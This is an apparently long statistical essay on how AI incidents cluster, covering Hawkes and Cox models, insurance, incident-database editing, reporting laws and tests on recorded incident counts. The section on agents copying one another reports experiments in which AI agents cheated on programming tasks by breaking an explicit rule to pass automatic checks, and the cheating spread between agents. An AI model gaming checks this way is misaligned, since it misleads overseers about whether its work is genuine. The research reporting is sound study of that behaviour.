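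A disruption at one provider resembles a batch. Similar weaknesses in separate systems are closer to a shared rate, since they can produce a steady flow of claims until someone notices the pattern. An insurer cannot predict the next batch from past claims, so it must hold enough capital in advance or limit the total it covers. After the first bad weeks of a lasting flaw, the insurer can expect more claims and raise prices or restrict new policies. But it is still bound by the policies it has already sold, and over a year a lasting flaw can cost more than a series of batches with the same average.

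These statements show what insurers fear, not how often it happens. The study with St. Gallen rests on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Zurich's main precedent is the global computer outage of 2024, when a faulty update to security software disabled about 8.5 million devices. Cueto points out that the outage had no direct connection with AI. Insurers also have a commercial interest in describing the danger as severe, because that helps to justify higher premiums and narrower cover. But their concern does not depend on a long record of claims. In the example above, the insurer would probably see no shared fault in its first hundred years, yet each year it would still run the risk of owing $1 billion.

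Insurers have changed their policies less than their warnings might suggest. The Decoder reports that the American insurer WR Berkley proposed excluding all claims resulting from any use of AI, while AIG told regulators that it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions it had proposed. By August 2026, other insurers, including QBE and Beazley, were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI, according to a Reuters report that Cueto cites. Hinton (2026) explains in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, read insurers' regulatory filings and found that most of the market had stated no position on AI losses. An insurer whose policies don't mention AI may still have to pay when a customer's AI system causes a loss that the policy covers. One faulty model could then lead to claims under thousands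 of policies that weren't priced for that risk.

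## Incidents that change the chance of the next one

In the compound Poisson and Cox examples, no incident causes another, but real incidents can affect each other. A successful scam may attract imitators, which raises the rate of further incidents. An embarrassing failure may push a developer to repair a model that thousands of products use, which lowers the rate. Either way, the rate depends on what has already happened, so increments are not independent, even for a forecaster who knows everything about the model version.

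### The Hawkes process

A Hawkes process, named after the statistician Alan Hawkes, is one in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Given everything that has happened before time t, the rate at time t is

λ₀ + g(t − T₁) + g(t − T₂) + …

Here λ₀ is the baseline rate, T₁, T₂ and so on are the times of earlier events, and g(s) is the amount an event adds to the rate at time s after it occurs. Usually, g is chosen so that this amount decays exponentially, starting at the event.

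The area under g is the branching ratio, η, the mean number of further events that each event directly causes. With a branching ratio of 0.5, an incident causes on average 0.5 others, which cause 0.25 more, and so on. Counting the original incident, the family averages 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 incidents. If 2.5 incidents a week arise without a predecessor, the mean is 5 a week. In general, the mean is λ₀/(1 − η). *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* (Laub, Lee and colleagues, 2024) explains that the process settles down to a finite mean only if η is below 1.

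The variance follows from the size of a family, S. Over a period much longer than most families last, the count behaves like a compound Poisson process in which each batch is a family. A family consists of its founder and the families of the founder's direct offspring, whose number is Poisson with mean 0.5. The formula for the variance of a compound Poisson count then gives

Var(S) = 0.5 × E[S²] = 0.5 × (Var(S) + 2²)

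so Var(S) is 4 and E[S²] is 8. With 2.5 new families a week, the variance grows by 2.5 × 8, or 20, a week, which is four times the mean. For any branching ratio below 1, the long-run variance-to-mean ratio is 1/(1 − η)². It is only 1.2 for a branching ratio of 0.1, but 100 for a branching ratio of 0.9.

Shorter counting periods lower the ratio because they split families of incidents between periods. Suppose the effect of an incident decays exponentially, and the incidents it directly causes follow after one week on average. A formula in Laub and colleagues' review then gives a ratio of 1.1 for daily counts, 1.6 for weekly counts and 3.5 for 13-week counts.

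### Contagion or a common cause

The clusters in a Hawkes process can closely resemble those from lasting flaws. In the example with a one-week delay, the incident counts of neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.28. Suppose instead that no incident causes another, but the developer replaces the model version at random moments, every two weeks on average. Each new version is equally likely to have a rate of 3.06 or 6.94 incidents a week. This Cox process has the same mean as the Hawkes process, the same variance over periods of any length, and the same correlation between any two periods. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (2022) notes that both kinds of model can reproduce the correlation between successive counts of cyber incidents.

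In the Hawkes process, preventing one incident also prevents the incidents it would have led to, on average one more. In the Cox process, those other incidents would still happen, and only a better version of the model would reduce them. A safety team that mistakes a lasting flaw for contagion may focus on containing individual incidents instead of repairing the model.

Analysts cannot tell from means, variances and correlations which process produced the incidents. They need data on the suspected common cause, or an experiment that controls who is exposed to an incident.

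### What cyber-attack records show

Public databases list software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, so cybersecurity has data on one common cause of attacks. One vulnerability can expose thousands of organisations, much as a flaw in a base model can affect many deployments. In *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation*, Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet (2023) fitted Hawkes models to the 2,528 attacks that Hackmageddon, a public database, recorded for 2021. A model that left out vulnerabilities gave a branching ratio of 0.61.

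They then let each newly published vulnerability also raise the rate of attacks. The branching ratio fell to 0.58 when they included the vulnerabilities that attackers in the database had used, and to 0.56 with a US government list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. With a much broader list of nearly 18,000 vulnerabilities for that year, it fell to 0.36. Preventing one attack would prevent about 1.6 others on average under the original estimate, but only about 0.6 under the last.

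Boumezoued and colleagues simulated attacks with a true branching ratio of 0.71 and frequent outside shocks. A model that ignored the shocks estimated the ratio at 1.04, which would mean that attacks multiply without limit, while a model that included them estimated 0.69.

The estimate of 0.36 is also provisional. The model may omit other common causes, which would make the true ratio lower still. On the other hand, the broad list grows by about 49 vulnerabilities a day, most of which attackers never use. If publications and recorded attacks both dip at weekends, the list may partly be a proxy for the working week.

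Growth in attacks, or in their recording, is a much more likely explanation than contagion for the correlation of 0.91 between attack counts in neighbouring months of 2018 to 2022. The number of recorded attacks doubled between 2018 and 2022. Boumezoued and colleagues cite the correlation as a reason to use a self-exciting model. But in the fitted model with a branching ratio of 0.61, the effect of an attack fades within days, so the implied correlation between neighbouring months is only about 0.03.

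Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, looked for self-excitation in 251 million alerts from an American university's intrusion-detection system. In a random sample of 1% of the alerts, a Hawkes process fitted better than a Poisson process with either a constant or a varying rate. The self-excitation was strongest in counts over one or two minutes and weakened quickly as the intervals widened towards 15 minutes. In the full data it was much weaker, and the alerts looked more like a Poisson process with a smoothly changing rate. This difference is puzzling, because random sampling breaks up clusters and should make self-excitation harder to find.

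The counts averaged about 4,300 alerts a minute with a standard deviation of about 2,800, so the variance was nearly 1,800 times the mean. A changing rate alone could explain that. One automated scan of a network can also set off many alerts, so an alert is not the same as an incident.

Analysts usually count AI incidents by the month or year, so contagion that works within minutes would not show up as a link between periods. It could still inflate the variance, because each family of incidents would look like a batch. If the average delay in the earlier example were an hour instead of a week, the correlation between neighbouring weeks would fall from 0.28 to less than 0.01, but the variance-to-mean ratio for weekly counts would rise from 1.6 to almost 4.

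### AI agents that copy one another

Experiments can test for contagion more directly by changing only what an AI system sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. The agents worked on programming tasks that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule, and Vaid measured how often they cheated.

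Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Other agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When that record showed a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

Part of the difference between agents working alone and agents working in a team came from the instructions. The team instructions included a sentence explaining how the automatic check decided which work to accept. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had seen no one else cheat. Among team agents who had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated. The sentence was therefore a common cause of cheating, which someone looking only at the team's results could mistake for contagion.

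But cheating was also contagious. When Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, a single one raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% in the model used for most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Rejected cheats could still do harm. When an AI reviewer had judged a cheat that remained in the record, 59 of 172 agents still cheated, even though the reviewer had rejected nearly all of these cheats.

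A simple Hawkes process would describe this behaviour poorly, because every event adds the same amount to its rate, and here the first accepted cheat had most of the effect. With three accepted cheats in the record instead of one, the share rose only from 96% to 100% in the main model and from 86% to 94% in GPT-4.1.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid controlled only the planted agents' cheating. Seeing honest neighbours fail may also have caused some of the cheating. In a separate experiment,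 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty record.

These results may not carry over to separate products that share a base model, because the models' weights did not change during the experiments and the cheating spread through what agents could read. In large teams with an empty record, only 2 of 314 agents cheated. When fresh agents took over with only their predecessors' notes, 39% cheated on a new problem if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if it had not. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

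A clinic's note-taking tool and a shop's assistant normally share no records, so a failure in one should not directly raise the failure rate in the other. It could if both tools read the same code repository or shared memory. Their developer might also train the next version on examples of the failure, though Vaid leaves open whether a cheat that enters a training set has a lasting effect. For now, attackers who reuse prompts that have worked are probably a more important link between incidents. The experiments measured rule-breaking, not harm. Nobody has a usable branching ratio for recorded AI incidents, partly because the data were too sparse for the one published attempt to estimate it.

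### Repair and withdrawal

An incident can also make later ones less likely by prompting the developer to replace the flawed version of the model. This is incompatible with a Poisson process, whose rate can change on a date fixed in advance but cannot depend on earlier incidents.

Suppose a flaw causes incidents at a rate of one a week, and the first incident leads to an immediate repair. At the outset, the chance of an incident in the second week is 23%. It falls to zero if there is an incident in the first week, because the flaw has been repaired, and rises to 63% if there is none. If nobody repaired the flaw, incidents in one week would instead suggest more in later weeks.

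The robotaxi company Cruise is a clear case of withdrawal. It suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged the person about 20 feet. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed the collision reports that companies must file in California. Cruise's reports fell from between 6 and 8 a month to almost none. In a Poisson process with a steady rate of 7 collisions a month, the probability of having none in a given month would be about 0.09%.

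The fall doesn't show whether the cars became safer per mile, because the fleet had stopped driving. One severe incident stopped the whole fleet, whereas the company had kept operating through many months with six or more collisions. A forecaster with only the monthly counts therefore could not have seen the change coming. Uber likewise suspended its self-driving tests in 2018, within nine days of a fatal crash.

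Withdrawal works this quickly only when one organisation controls every copy. OpenAI, for example, could return all ChatGPT users to the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day. Abraham and colleagues contrast robotaxis with deepfake tools, which users had copied thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub before any authority could act. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of the tools, they found that deepfake incidents rose above their earlier level in March 2022 and stayed above it for the remaining 43 months of the data. The developer of a base model can likewise repair or withdraw it for every customer at once if it runs only on the developer's servers, but cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

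### When clustering and repair offset each other

Some models of cyber-attacks include both effects. *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026) adapts a model from epidemiology, dividing firms into exposed, infected, and recovered or secured. Infected firms raise the rate of new attacks and each firm that leaves the infected group lowers it, so an outbreak grows at first and later dies out.

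A smaller change to the Hawkes process shows how this affects counts. Suppose each incident directly causes half an incident on average, after a mean delay of one week, but also prompts repairs that prevent half an incident on average, after a mean delay of 13 weeks. The table gives the variance-to-mean ratio with each effect alone and with both. The baseline rate is 2.5 incidents a week with only the first effect, 7.5 with only the second and 5 with both, which keeps the mean at 5 a week. The calculation does not prevent the rate from going negative, but this hardly matters here because the rate would seldom come near zero.

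| Length of period | Imitation only | Repair only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.6 | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| 13 weeks | 3.5 | 0.73 | 2.1 |
| One year | 3.9 | 0.54 | 1.3 |
| Long-run limit | 4 | 0.44 | 1 |

Over long periods, only the net effect of an incident matters. When both effects are present they cancel, so the ratio approaches 1, as in a Poisson process, even though every incident changes the rate for months. An analyst with ten yearly totals would probably not notice anything wrong with the Poisson model, because an estimate of the ratio from ten Poisson counts has a standard error of about 0.5.

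Counting incidents over shorter periods would show more. When both imitation and repairs are at work, counts in neighbouring weeks have a correlation of about 0.2, because imitation acts first, and counts in neighbouring quarters have a correlation of about −0.2, because the repairs have begun to work. A long enough weekly record could show both effects, provided that incident reporting did not change over that time.

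## From incidents to reports

Before an incident appears in a database, someone has to notice it, write it up and decide whether it is new. Each step can make unrelated incidents look linked or hide a real link. The reports may therefore not follow a Poisson process even if the incidents do, and they may appear to follow one even when the incidents share one flaw.

### Which incidents get in

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, a record of it must survive, someone must report it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. Biases at different stages multiply. An incident with a 90% chance of passing each filter has a 53% chance of passing all six, but one with a 60%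 chance at each has only a 4.7% chance. Dramatic, English-language cases with vocal victims are the most likely to pass all six.

Losing most incidents in this way does not in itself invalidate the Poisson model. If incidents follow a Poisson process with a rate of 20 a week, and each independently has a 25% chance of being recorded, then by the thinning theorem the entries also form a Poisson process, with a rate of 5 a week. This chance can also change over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how public attention brings in more reports as AI use grows, while routine incidents lose coverage as AI becomes ordinary. If the chance rose from 25% to 40%, the rate of entries would rise from 5 to 8 a week with no extra incidents, but the entries would still form a Poisson process.

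The theorem no longer applies when covering one incident changes the chance that others are covered. Suppose that, of the 20 incidents a week, on average one is a big story that journalists always cover. In weeks without a big story they cover 10% of the other incidents, and in weeks with at least one they cover 40%. The record then averages 6.5 entries a week with a variance of 18.3, a variance-to-mean ratio of 2.8, although the incidents are independent. If the interest lasts into the following week, the counts for neighbouring weeks become correlated.

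A shared base model probably strengthens this effect. Once a court has traced invented citations to ChatGPT, judges and reporters know what to look for in other filings, so more incidents pass the second filter.

Statistical evidence that attention increases reporting is weak. After adjusting for time and the availability of tools, Abraham and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in Google searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88% more recorded deepfake incidents. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.12), and incidents may also lead people to search.

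Of the 148 entries that Atherton listed in August 2026, fifteen concern Kosovo, and twelve of these have consecutive numbers. Reports about an election had prompted a search for earlier cases, so the incidents date from August 2025 to May 2026. Another five consecutive entries link ChatGPT to violent attacks in the United States, Finland and Israel. These events are up to 14 months apart, although the order of entry makes them look like a sudden run of failures in one company's product.

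### How long they take

If incidents form a Poisson process and their reporting delays are independent, the displacement theorem implies that the entries also form a Poisson process. Real delays vary widely. For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues found a mean of 170 days between incident and report, although the curve they fitted implies a median of about 17 days. Deepfake incidents before 2019 often took years to be reported, but after 2021 the median delay was one day and the mean was 17 days.

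Editors add a further delay. Of the entries numbered 1471 to 1592 in Atherton's August list, 119 have an incident date. Only 41 of those incidents happened in the quarter when editors added them, and the oldest is dated January 2020.

A change in the usual reporting delay can look like a change in the number of incidents. If incidents occur at 5 a week and the delay drops from 20 weeks to 4 for all new incidents, reports of old and new incidents arrive together for 16 weeks, at a combined rate of 10 a week. The reports still follow a Poisson process, but their rate doubles without any change in safety.

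Reporting delays also leave the latest months incomplete. Abraham and colleagues corrected for this by scaling up recent deepfake counts, by up to five times for the latest month. This scaling corrects the average but not the variance, because multiplying a Poisson count by five raises its variance-to-mean ratio from 1 to 5.

When an editor enters incidents in batches, the delays between incident and entry are not independent. Suppose incidents occur at 5 a week, and each week there is a 25% chance that the editor clears the whole backlog. The mean is still 5 entries a week, but the variance is 155. Past counts also help predict the next one. The forecast is 1.25 entries for the week after a clearance, and 5 after three empty weeks. Sorting the entries by incident date removes the effect once the backlog is clear.

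A few people submit most of the reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 and found that most submitters had sent one report, while a handful, mostly current or former editors, had sent hundreds each. According to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), seven submitters accounted for more than 70% of incidents. One person's absence can therefore affect the statistics. If an editor who supplies half of 30 monthly entries is away for one month in six, at random, the variance-to-mean ratio of the monthly count rises from 1 to 2.1.

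### Several reports of one incident

Richards and colleagues counted 4,743 reports of 962 incidents, an average of 4.9 per incident, with a range of 1 to 58. Even if the incidents were a Poisson process and each received the same number of reports, the number of reports over long periods would have a variance-to-mean ratio of 4.9. Unequal coverage raises the ratio. If 90% of incidents had two reports and 10% had 31, the average would still be 4.9, but the ratio would be about 20.

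A database can avoid this by counting incidents instead of reports, but its editors then need a rule for what counts as one incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to attach a later source about the same event to the existing entry, even if the source is a lawsuit, a recall or a regulator's finding. A separate event can be a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Editors may still give it its own entry when merging would obscure differences in the people, places or responses involved. A coordinated campaign can be one incident, but an event within it can also have its own entry, and one report may support both entries.

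Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, explain why no simple rule works for counting incidents. A popular chatbot that rarely invents facts can still mislead thousands of people in nearly the same way. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. An editor could enter the scandal as one incident or enter each family's case separately. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty components came into use.

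### One flaw under different rules

Suppose 10 unrelated incidents occur a month, and faults in a shared base model arrive as a Poisson process averaging one a month. Each fault causes one incident in each of 20 products. The table shows the monthly record under three grouping rules.

| Grouping rule | Mean | Variance | Variance-to-mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for every incident | 30 | 410 | 13.7 |
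| One entry for each fault | 11 | 11 | 1 |
| One entry for each fault, plus four for the best-documented products | 15 | 35 | 2.3 |

The failures are the same in every row, but if the record has only one entry for each fault, no test on it could show that 20 products fail together.

Grouping can also make entries dependent even when the incidents are independent. If lawyers file invented citations independently at a rate of 5 a week, and an editor adds every case from the week after an entry to that entry, no new entry can appear during that week. The gap between entries then averages 1.2 weeks. Over long periods, the variance-to-mean ratio of the entry counts falls to about 0.03, compared with 1 for a Poisson process, so the entries are far more regular.

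The guide does not fully settle how to group products that share a base model. Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include its interface and workflow, so an editor could treat two products built on one model as different systems. Editors must not guess the developer from a model's popularity or the style of its output. If they don't know which system was involved, they should usually link two incidents as related instead of calling one a variant of the other. The record may therefore not show that two incidents involved the same model.

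The guide also excludes ordinary service outages, however many users they affect, unless a source documents a serious consequence. This is reasonable for a database of harms, but it leaves out many simultaneous failures, because an outage at a model's developer is one of the most obvious ways for many deployments to fail at once.

### Which date an incident gets

Atherton and McGregor prefer to date an incident by the harmful event, or by the first harm in a continuing episode. If editors cannot establish either date, they can fall back, in order, on the first known event in a series; a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation; the first public report; and the publication date of the main source.

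Editors seem to enter the first of the month when they know only the month of an incident. Of the 119 dated entries from Atherton's list, 14 fall on the first of a month, compared with about four expected by chance. This hardly affects monthly counts. Dating an incident by its lawsuit is more serious, because it can move the incident by years and can give several old harms that surface in one complaint the same date.

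The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”* describes its criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules. The second version of the guide, dated 1 October 2026, clarified that a campaign and an event within it can have separate entries. If editors now create more such pairs, the count of entries will rise and become more clustered even if the incidents don't change.

### How the OECD monitor groups news

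The OECD's monitor uses software for most of its grouping. A news service first gathers articles into events. The monitor then compares each new event's summary with those it already holds and selects the ten most similar, and a language model decides whether any of them describe the same incident. According to the OECD, an event takes in new articles for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate event by mistake.

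Repeat coverage can look like contagion when it is counted as new incidents. If 5 incidents occur a week and one in five gets fresh coverage a week later, perhaps after an apology or a lawsuit, the monitor may record an average of 6 a week. Each weekly count is still exactly Poisson, but the counts in neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.17.

Comparing summaries can also obscure a flaw that many deployments share. If the AI assistants at 20 shops fail in the same way on the same day, the summaries may be so alike that the monitor merges them into one incident. The monitor may keep reports from a clinic and a bank separate, even when the same flaw affects both, because the stories have little wording in common. The grouping depends on how journalists describe the failures, not on which base model caused them.

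Even the monitor's average output is uncertain. The OECD's description of its method gives two different figures, about 10 and about 30 incidents and hazards a day. The total listed by the OECD rose from 17,991 at the end of September 2026 to about 19,660 in early December, an average of about 25 a day. Some of this growth may come from the OECD reclassifying older events.

### Press coverage against compulsory filings

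California's compulsory collision reports allow a direct check of press coverage. Abraham and colleagues compared them with 75 incidents involving self-driving or driver-assistance systems in the AI Incident Database. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had at most 4 incidents in any month and none in 54% of months, while the official count reached 22 in one month.

The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12. Shifting the database's series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised it only to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues also used the level and trend of each series to assign every month to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two series agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. (They give the number of months as 85, but the stated period contains 74.)

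These figures show that the database is a poor guide to monthly collisions in California. They don't show that coverage of one crash affects coverage of another. Suppose collisions followed a Poisson process averaging 10 a month, and each had an independent 6% chance of being covered by journalists. The database would then average 0.6 incidents a month, as it actually did, and the correlation between the two monthly counts would be about 0.24. With only 74 months of data, chance could easily lower that to the observed 0.12. The two records also differ in scope, because the database includes near misses and incidents outside California.

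The suspension of Cruise's robotaxis in October 2023 is more suggestive. The company's official collision reports then fell almost to zero, but the database's count of incidents was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a spike in media coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but it is what we would expect if a notorious crash drew attention to others.

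### What the law requires companies to report

The European Union's AI Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Article 73 requires providers of these systems to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

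The Act as passed in 2024 set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, in some cases until August 2028. A postponement would leave Article 73 with little to apply to.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm.

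California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury;
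- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

An invented citation or an ordinary deepfake scam would not qualify.

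These laws also group incidents differently. If a flaw in one base model caused serious incidents in 40 high-risk products from different companies, Article 73 could produce 40 filings, while SB 53 would require at most a filing from the model's developer. The deadlines start at awareness or discovery, so if all 40 companies learned of the flaw from the same announcement, their filings could arrive within two weeks, even if the incidents were spread over months.

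Even when reporting is compulsory, the same incident can appear more than once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* uses notices under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, as one measure of AI incidents. Several users may send notices about the same incident, and an analyst can't remove the duplicates from the published totals.

Researchers will probably get little detail from SB 53. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but only in anonymised and aggregated form. A yearly total cannot show whether the incidents all came in one week or were spread over the year.

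## Tests and forecasts on recorded AI incidents

Researchers have fitted statistical models to self-driving incidents, deepfake incidents, chatbot outages and annual incident totals. The self-driving counts look nearly Poisson, but they are so low that they could look much the same even if the rate varied fourfold. Deepfakes and outages are clearly clustered, but either a changing rate or shared faults could explain this. None of the incident records names the base model behind every entry, so researchers can't use them to test directly how sharing a base model affects incidents.

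### Three tests

The dispersion test compares the scatter of a set of counts with their mean. For n counts x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the statistic is

D = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / x̄

If the counts come from a Poisson process with a constant rate, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has mean n − 1 and variance 2(n − 1). Dividing D by n − 1 gives the sample's variance-to-mean ratio.

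Atherton's four quarterly roundups, with 101, 108, 109 and 148 entries, give a D of 11.7 on 3 degrees of freedom. A Poisson process would produce a value that high less than 1% of the time. Fifteen of the entries are about Kosovo and came from one editor's search for old cases. Without them, D falls to 5.2 and the probability rises to 16%, so the result is no longer significant.

A second test uses the gaps between events. In a constant-rate Poisson process, the gaps are exponentially distributed, so the median gap is ln 2 (about 0.69) times the mean gap. Clustering lowers this ratio because it produces many short gaps and a few long ones. The test needs accurate event times, which incident databases often lack.

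The third test measures autocorrelation, the correlation between the count in one period and the count in a later one. If n counts are independent, about 95% of sample autocorrelations fall within 1.96/√n of zero.

| Cause | Dispersion | Gaps | Correlation between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batches at one instant | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Flaws that last as long as a version | Detects, if the record covers several versions | Detects, if the record covers several versions | Detects, if the record covers several versions |
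| Incidents that cause others | Detects | Detects | Detects, unless the periods are much longer than the delay |
| Growth in use, with independent incidents | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |

An analyst therefore has to allow for growth in use before reading a failed test as evidence of dependence.

### Self-driving cars and deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues found that monthly counts from the AI Incident Database, apparently of reports rather than incidents, had a variance 12 to 14 times the mean. Repeated coverage of the same incidents could explain this entire ratio in the self-driving data. The 75 self-driving incidents had 565 reports, an average of 7.5 each. That average alone would make the ratio at least 7.5 over long periods, and a standard deviation of six or seven reports per incident would raise it to 12 to 14.

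When Abraham and colleagues counted self-driving incidents by the date they occurred, almost all of the overdispersion disappeared. Over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025, the mean was 0.62 incidents a month and the variance was 0.75. There were no incidents in 73 of those months, and a Poisson distribution with that mean predicts 69. They conclude that a Poisson process describes the series well.

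The dispersion test gives that conclusion less support. D is 127 × 0.75/0.62, or about 154, on 127 degrees of freedom, and a constant-rate Poisson process would produce a larger D about 5% of the time. Rounding in the published figures alone could move this probability to between 4% and 7%. The mean of 0.62 also seems to include a correction for late reports, since 75 incidents in 128 months average only 0.59, so the result is approximate.

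Part of the excess variance comes from a trend. Abraham and colleagues estimate that the expected count rose by 44% every 37 months. That trend would account for about 0.05 of the 0.13 by which the variance exceeds the mean. The remaining ratio of about 1.13 could easily arise by chance. With the trend included, a negative binomial model, which allows the variance to exceed the mean, improved the log-likelihood only from −132.49 to −132.39, far too little to justify an extra parameter.

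Each month's figure also depends little on earlier months. In the best-fitting time-series model, an unexpectedly high month raises the next month's forecast by less than 5% of the excess. However, the series combines several companies' cars, which run different software, so a flaw in one fleet could be hard to see in the total.

Deepfake incidents, by contrast, varied more than a Poisson model predicts. Abraham and colleagues fitted one to 296 incidents over 103 months. The dispersion ratio was 1.85, and the chi-squared statistic was 185.2 on 99 degrees of freedom. If the model were right, a statistic this large would have a probability of less than one in a million. The degrees of freedom imply four fitted coefficients, so the model apparently allowed for a curved trend, media attention and the availability of deepfake tools. A negative binomial model raised the log-likelihood from −169.7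 to −151.2.

Some of this overdispersion may come from the correction for late reports. Abraham and colleagues instead point to the "viral" nature of deepfakes, citing the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024. But a famous case adds incidents to the record only if it inspires imitators or leads editors to find other cases, and the test cannot distinguish between these two effects. None of these explanations involves a fault in a shared base model.

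### How little sparse counts can show

The self-driving counts could hide large differences between software versions. Suppose the rate is 0.25 incidents a month in half of the months and 0.99 in the other half. The mean is again 0.62, and the rates differ by a factor of about four, as in the earlier Cox example, where versions had either 2 or 8 incidents a week. The variance-to-mean ratio was 2.8 for the weekly counts in that example but is only 1.22 here, because when counts are this small, most of their variance comes from Poisson randomness rather than from changes in the rate.

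With 128 months of data, the dispersion test rejects the Poisson model at the 5% level only if the sample variance-to-mean ratio is above about 1.21. If some versions were four times as dangerous as others, the ratio would average almost exactly that, so the test would detect the difference only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 300 months, or 25 years, of data. The ratio in the real data is 1.21, so although the series looks nearly Poisson, it is also consistent with a fourfold difference.

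The other possible departures are no easier to detect. If one fault in ten immediately caused a second incident, the ratio would be 1.18 and the test would detect it about 40% of the time. The fourfold difference would give neighbouring months under the same version a correlation of 0.18, barely above the 0.17 threshold for a series of this length.

Abraham and colleagues also considered a Hawkes process, but had too few incidents to estimate one reliably. Simulations by Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A new method for augmenting short time series*, show that this problem is common. They were studying pain episodes in sickle cell disease, and first tested their method on artificial series of 30 events each, half from a Poisson process and half from a Hawkes process in which each event directly caused 0.57 others on average. A single series often did not show which process had generated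 it. In a separate simulation, short series generated by a Hawkes process still tended to favour the Poisson model.

Utkarsh and colleagues got clear answers by pooling ten similar series. A researcher could pool incident series from several robotaxi fleets or several chatbots in the same way, but would have to assume that all the series follow the same process.

### Outages at three providers

Outages give much denser data. Most are not AI incidents in the sense used here, because they may harm nobody, but companies record them to the minute and name the products they affect. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers the public status reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI up to the end of August 2024. The table uses the paper's mean and median times between the starts of successive service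 incidents.

| Service | Incidents | Mean gap (days) | Median gap (days) | Median divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 242 | 5.64 | 1.99 | 0.35 |
| ChatGPT | 157 | 4.01 | 2.04 | 0.51 |
| DALL·E | 34 | 18.24 | 4.63 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI Playground | 36 | 39.93 | 16.80 | 0.42 |
| Anthropic's API | 80 | 5.22 | 2.09 | 0.40 |
| Claude | 90 | 4.79 | 1.74 | 0.36 |
| Anthropic Console | 72 | 5.73 | 1.90 | 0.33 |
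| Character.AI | 41 | 8.74 | 3.94 | 0.45 |

Every ratio is at least two standard errors below the 0.69 expected under a constant-rate Poisson process, and the ratio for OpenAI's API is about seven standard errors below. Incidents at most of these services therefore do not have both a constant rate and independent increments.

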